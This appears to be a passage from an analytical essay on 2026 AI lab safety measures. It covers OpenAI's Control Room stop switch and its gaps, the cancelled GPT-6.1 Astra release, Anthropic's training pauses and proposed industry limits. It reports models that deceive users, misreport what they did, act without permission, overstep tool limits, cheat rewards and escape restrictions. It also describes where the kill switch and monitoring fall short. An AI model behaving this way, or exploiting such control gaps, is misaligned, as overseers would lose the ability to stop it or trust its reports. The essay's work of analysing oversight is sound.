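In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service for stopping models in its research systems. The service halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it (OpenAI, *Control Room*). *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once someone stops the job, Control Room refuses all its further requests. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses requests from every job.

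Because this switch doesn't depend on the model's willingness to stop, it cuts off output from a model with a completely wrong objective just as it does from a well-behaved one, unless the model can interfere with the service. The design also resembles two earlier proposals. Carey wanted shutdown to depend on a module small enough for engineers to check thoroughly, and OpenAI put the switch in the part of its system with relatively few, uniform routes through the code. Holtman suggested that an agent should stop whenever a regular permission message failed to arrive, and the software around OpenAI's model enforces a similar rule.

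The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the job. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. An hour could therefore pass before anyone used the switch. Monitoring systems can now send a stop request to Control Room themselves, which should shorten the delay when they recognise a problem.

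Control Room can't undo what a model has already done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the underlying research process may keep running after the model has stopped, though it can't get any more output from the model. A program the model already started might therefore keep running. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures for how often it has used the switch or how many stops were false alarms.

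Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case, less than two months after OpenAI called such cases an aspiration. This is a real change because someone can now refuse a job, but whether it makes training safer depends on how strong a safety case must be to be approved.

OpenAI has been fairly open about relying on these measures because it can't yet rely on its models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that alignment is less certain during training, so the company depends more on sandboxing and monitoring at that stage. Alignment becomes more important as models get wider access. The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

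Arbital's non-adversarial principle would count against training a system that OpenAI expects it may have to restrain. OpenAI answers that having several layers of protection makes each one less critical. This is a good answer if the layers fail for different reasons. But OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. If the attacking agents, the monitors and the system under test shared a fault, several layers could fail together.

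### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, which makes this case closer than the others to the laboratory's problem. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

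OpenAI's safety measure was to withhold the model. The evidence came from alignment tests and a comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which had come out less than a month before. Such a comparison can justify stopping even if nobody knows exactly how much deception is acceptable, because it shows that the new model is worse than one already in use. A favorable comparison would be weaker grounds for release, because a model slightly more honest than its predecessor might still be too dishonest for a job with greater permissions.

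The company planned to keep the base model, the network as it was before this round of reinforcement learning, and train future GPT-6 models from it. That makes sense if the reinforcement learning caused the fault. Similarly, the laboratory could discard an agent that had learned to cheat and start again from the version before it learned to.

The base model might still have contributed to the fault. Jose and Stastny's experiments suggested that associations a model already has can affect what it learns from a reward for cheating. A second round of training could then produce a similar fault, even with better rewards. After its decision, OpenAI therefore still had to show that the new training had removed the problem from the next model and hadn't just made it harder to detect.

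Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed the cancellation to the "normal course" of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. A model that ignores instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, so there were both safety and commercial reasons to cancel it. That doesn't make the decision less sensible, but one can't infer from it whether OpenAI would make the harder decision to cancel a model that customers loved and that failed only a safety test.

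### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer, as it reported on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An environment is the set of tasks, tools and rewards in which a model learns. Pausing some environments is narrower than pausing a model. If the laboratory suspected that a few of its test suites were teaching the agent to cheat, it could drop those and carry on with the rest, but this would work only if the remaining tasks didn't also teach it to cheat.

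On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a larger delay: the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large collection of data. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or reasonable concern about one, had caused the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that Anthropic had decided to demand a higher standard of safety for the next generation than it had reached.

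Anthropic delayed because its safety measures were behind its plans, so nobody had to identify a fault in a particular system. Delaying at that stage is less disruptive than finding out that the measures don't work once a powerful model exists. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and began training sensitive models on isolated computers. It also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

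That number is difficult to interpret as evidence. It shows that the company had a great deal of work to do and did a great deal of it, but not how many vulnerabilities remain or how serious they are. Estimating that would require something like a second search by people who hadn't seen the first list. It would be reassuring if they found mostly known problems.

Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had also agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, which gives outsiders some chance to disagree with the company's judgement.

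Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. Two weeks could be enough to run a prepared set of tests, but it is a short time to notice faults that appear only in long use, like the ones OpenAI found in July. The right length depends on what Anthropic plans to find out during the wait. The wait matters more because AI already speeds up the work. A METR study from November found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

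The delay is consistent with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause, because a company can delay without having promised to. Mowshowitz had argued in September that Anthropic was far enough ahead to hold back its next models. If he was right, we can learn little from the delay about what the company would do if it were behind its competitors.

### What a pause leaves running

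None of these pauses stopped all of a company's work. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stated that the company was not pausing all research, training or products for customers.

| Decision | What the company stopped | What it carried on or planned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, the largest planned run, and many uses of Astra | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer products |
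| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Security work, including attacks on its own research environments |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The release | More training from the same base model |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research, which would recover part of the lost time |

Each company stopped the step that worried it most and took smaller ones, so these decisions were not a simple choice between going on and stopping. This is often the best policy, since smaller runs can show whether a safety measure works when a failure would do less harm. The risk is that the smaller steps also make the next large one possible. UA.News reports that Anthropic expected its continuing research to make up for some of the delay, but not all. A six-week pause in pretraining may therefore delay the next model by less than six weeks.

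A partial pause also depends on the company correctly identifying which part of its work is dangerous. Before July, OpenAI had decided which activities most needed monitoring, but the worst incident came from a different activity.

### Limits for the whole industry

A company that pauses alone can fall behind competitors that don't. OpenAI made this argument on the same day as Amodei's announcement. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before their models cross agreed capability thresholds. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards.

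Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also argued that even a system that followed human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. They would therefore limit how far AI may surpass human abilities and raise the limit as safety techniques improved. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. In Carey and Everitt's terms, this is largely a condition for vigilance, and it leaves out obedience and caution.

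OpenAI proposes to measure capability partly by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Perplexity is simple but has serious limitations as a threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories. Perplexity also misses gains from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

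The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Amodei wants legislation, because he thinks voluntary measures can't ensure that everyone complies. His principles would require companies to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models, and a regulator could block the release of any that were too dangerous. At least for releases, this would take the final decision away from the company that stands to profit, but the regulator would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

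### The evidence the companies accepted

The companies accepted mainly three kinds of evidence for continuing: the behaviour of smaller or earlier models, tests modelled on past failures, and attacks on their own defences followed by repairs. They required much less evidence to stop. A single incident, a possible Critical capability or a poor comparison with an older model was enough. Requiring less evidence to stop is right when the possible loss is large, because a mistaken restart might do far more harm than a mistaken pause of a few weeks.

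In August, OpenAI judged that some training could safely resume under its new controls. About a month later, a model got past its restrictions, which shows that the evidence available in August didn't establish that containment would hold. The decision to resume might still have been a reasonable risk, since OpenAI says the incident did limited damage. A longer period without a known incident would be more encouraging, provided the monitors could see what the models were doing.

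The August post also contains no estimate of the chance of harm or of the loss that OpenAI was prepared to risk. Without those figures, outsiders can't apply anything like the break-even rule to the decision, and people who agree about every test result may still disagree about whether to restart. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't publish its detailed account of the tests until 23 October, too late for anyone who found a mistake in its reasoning to prevent the restart.
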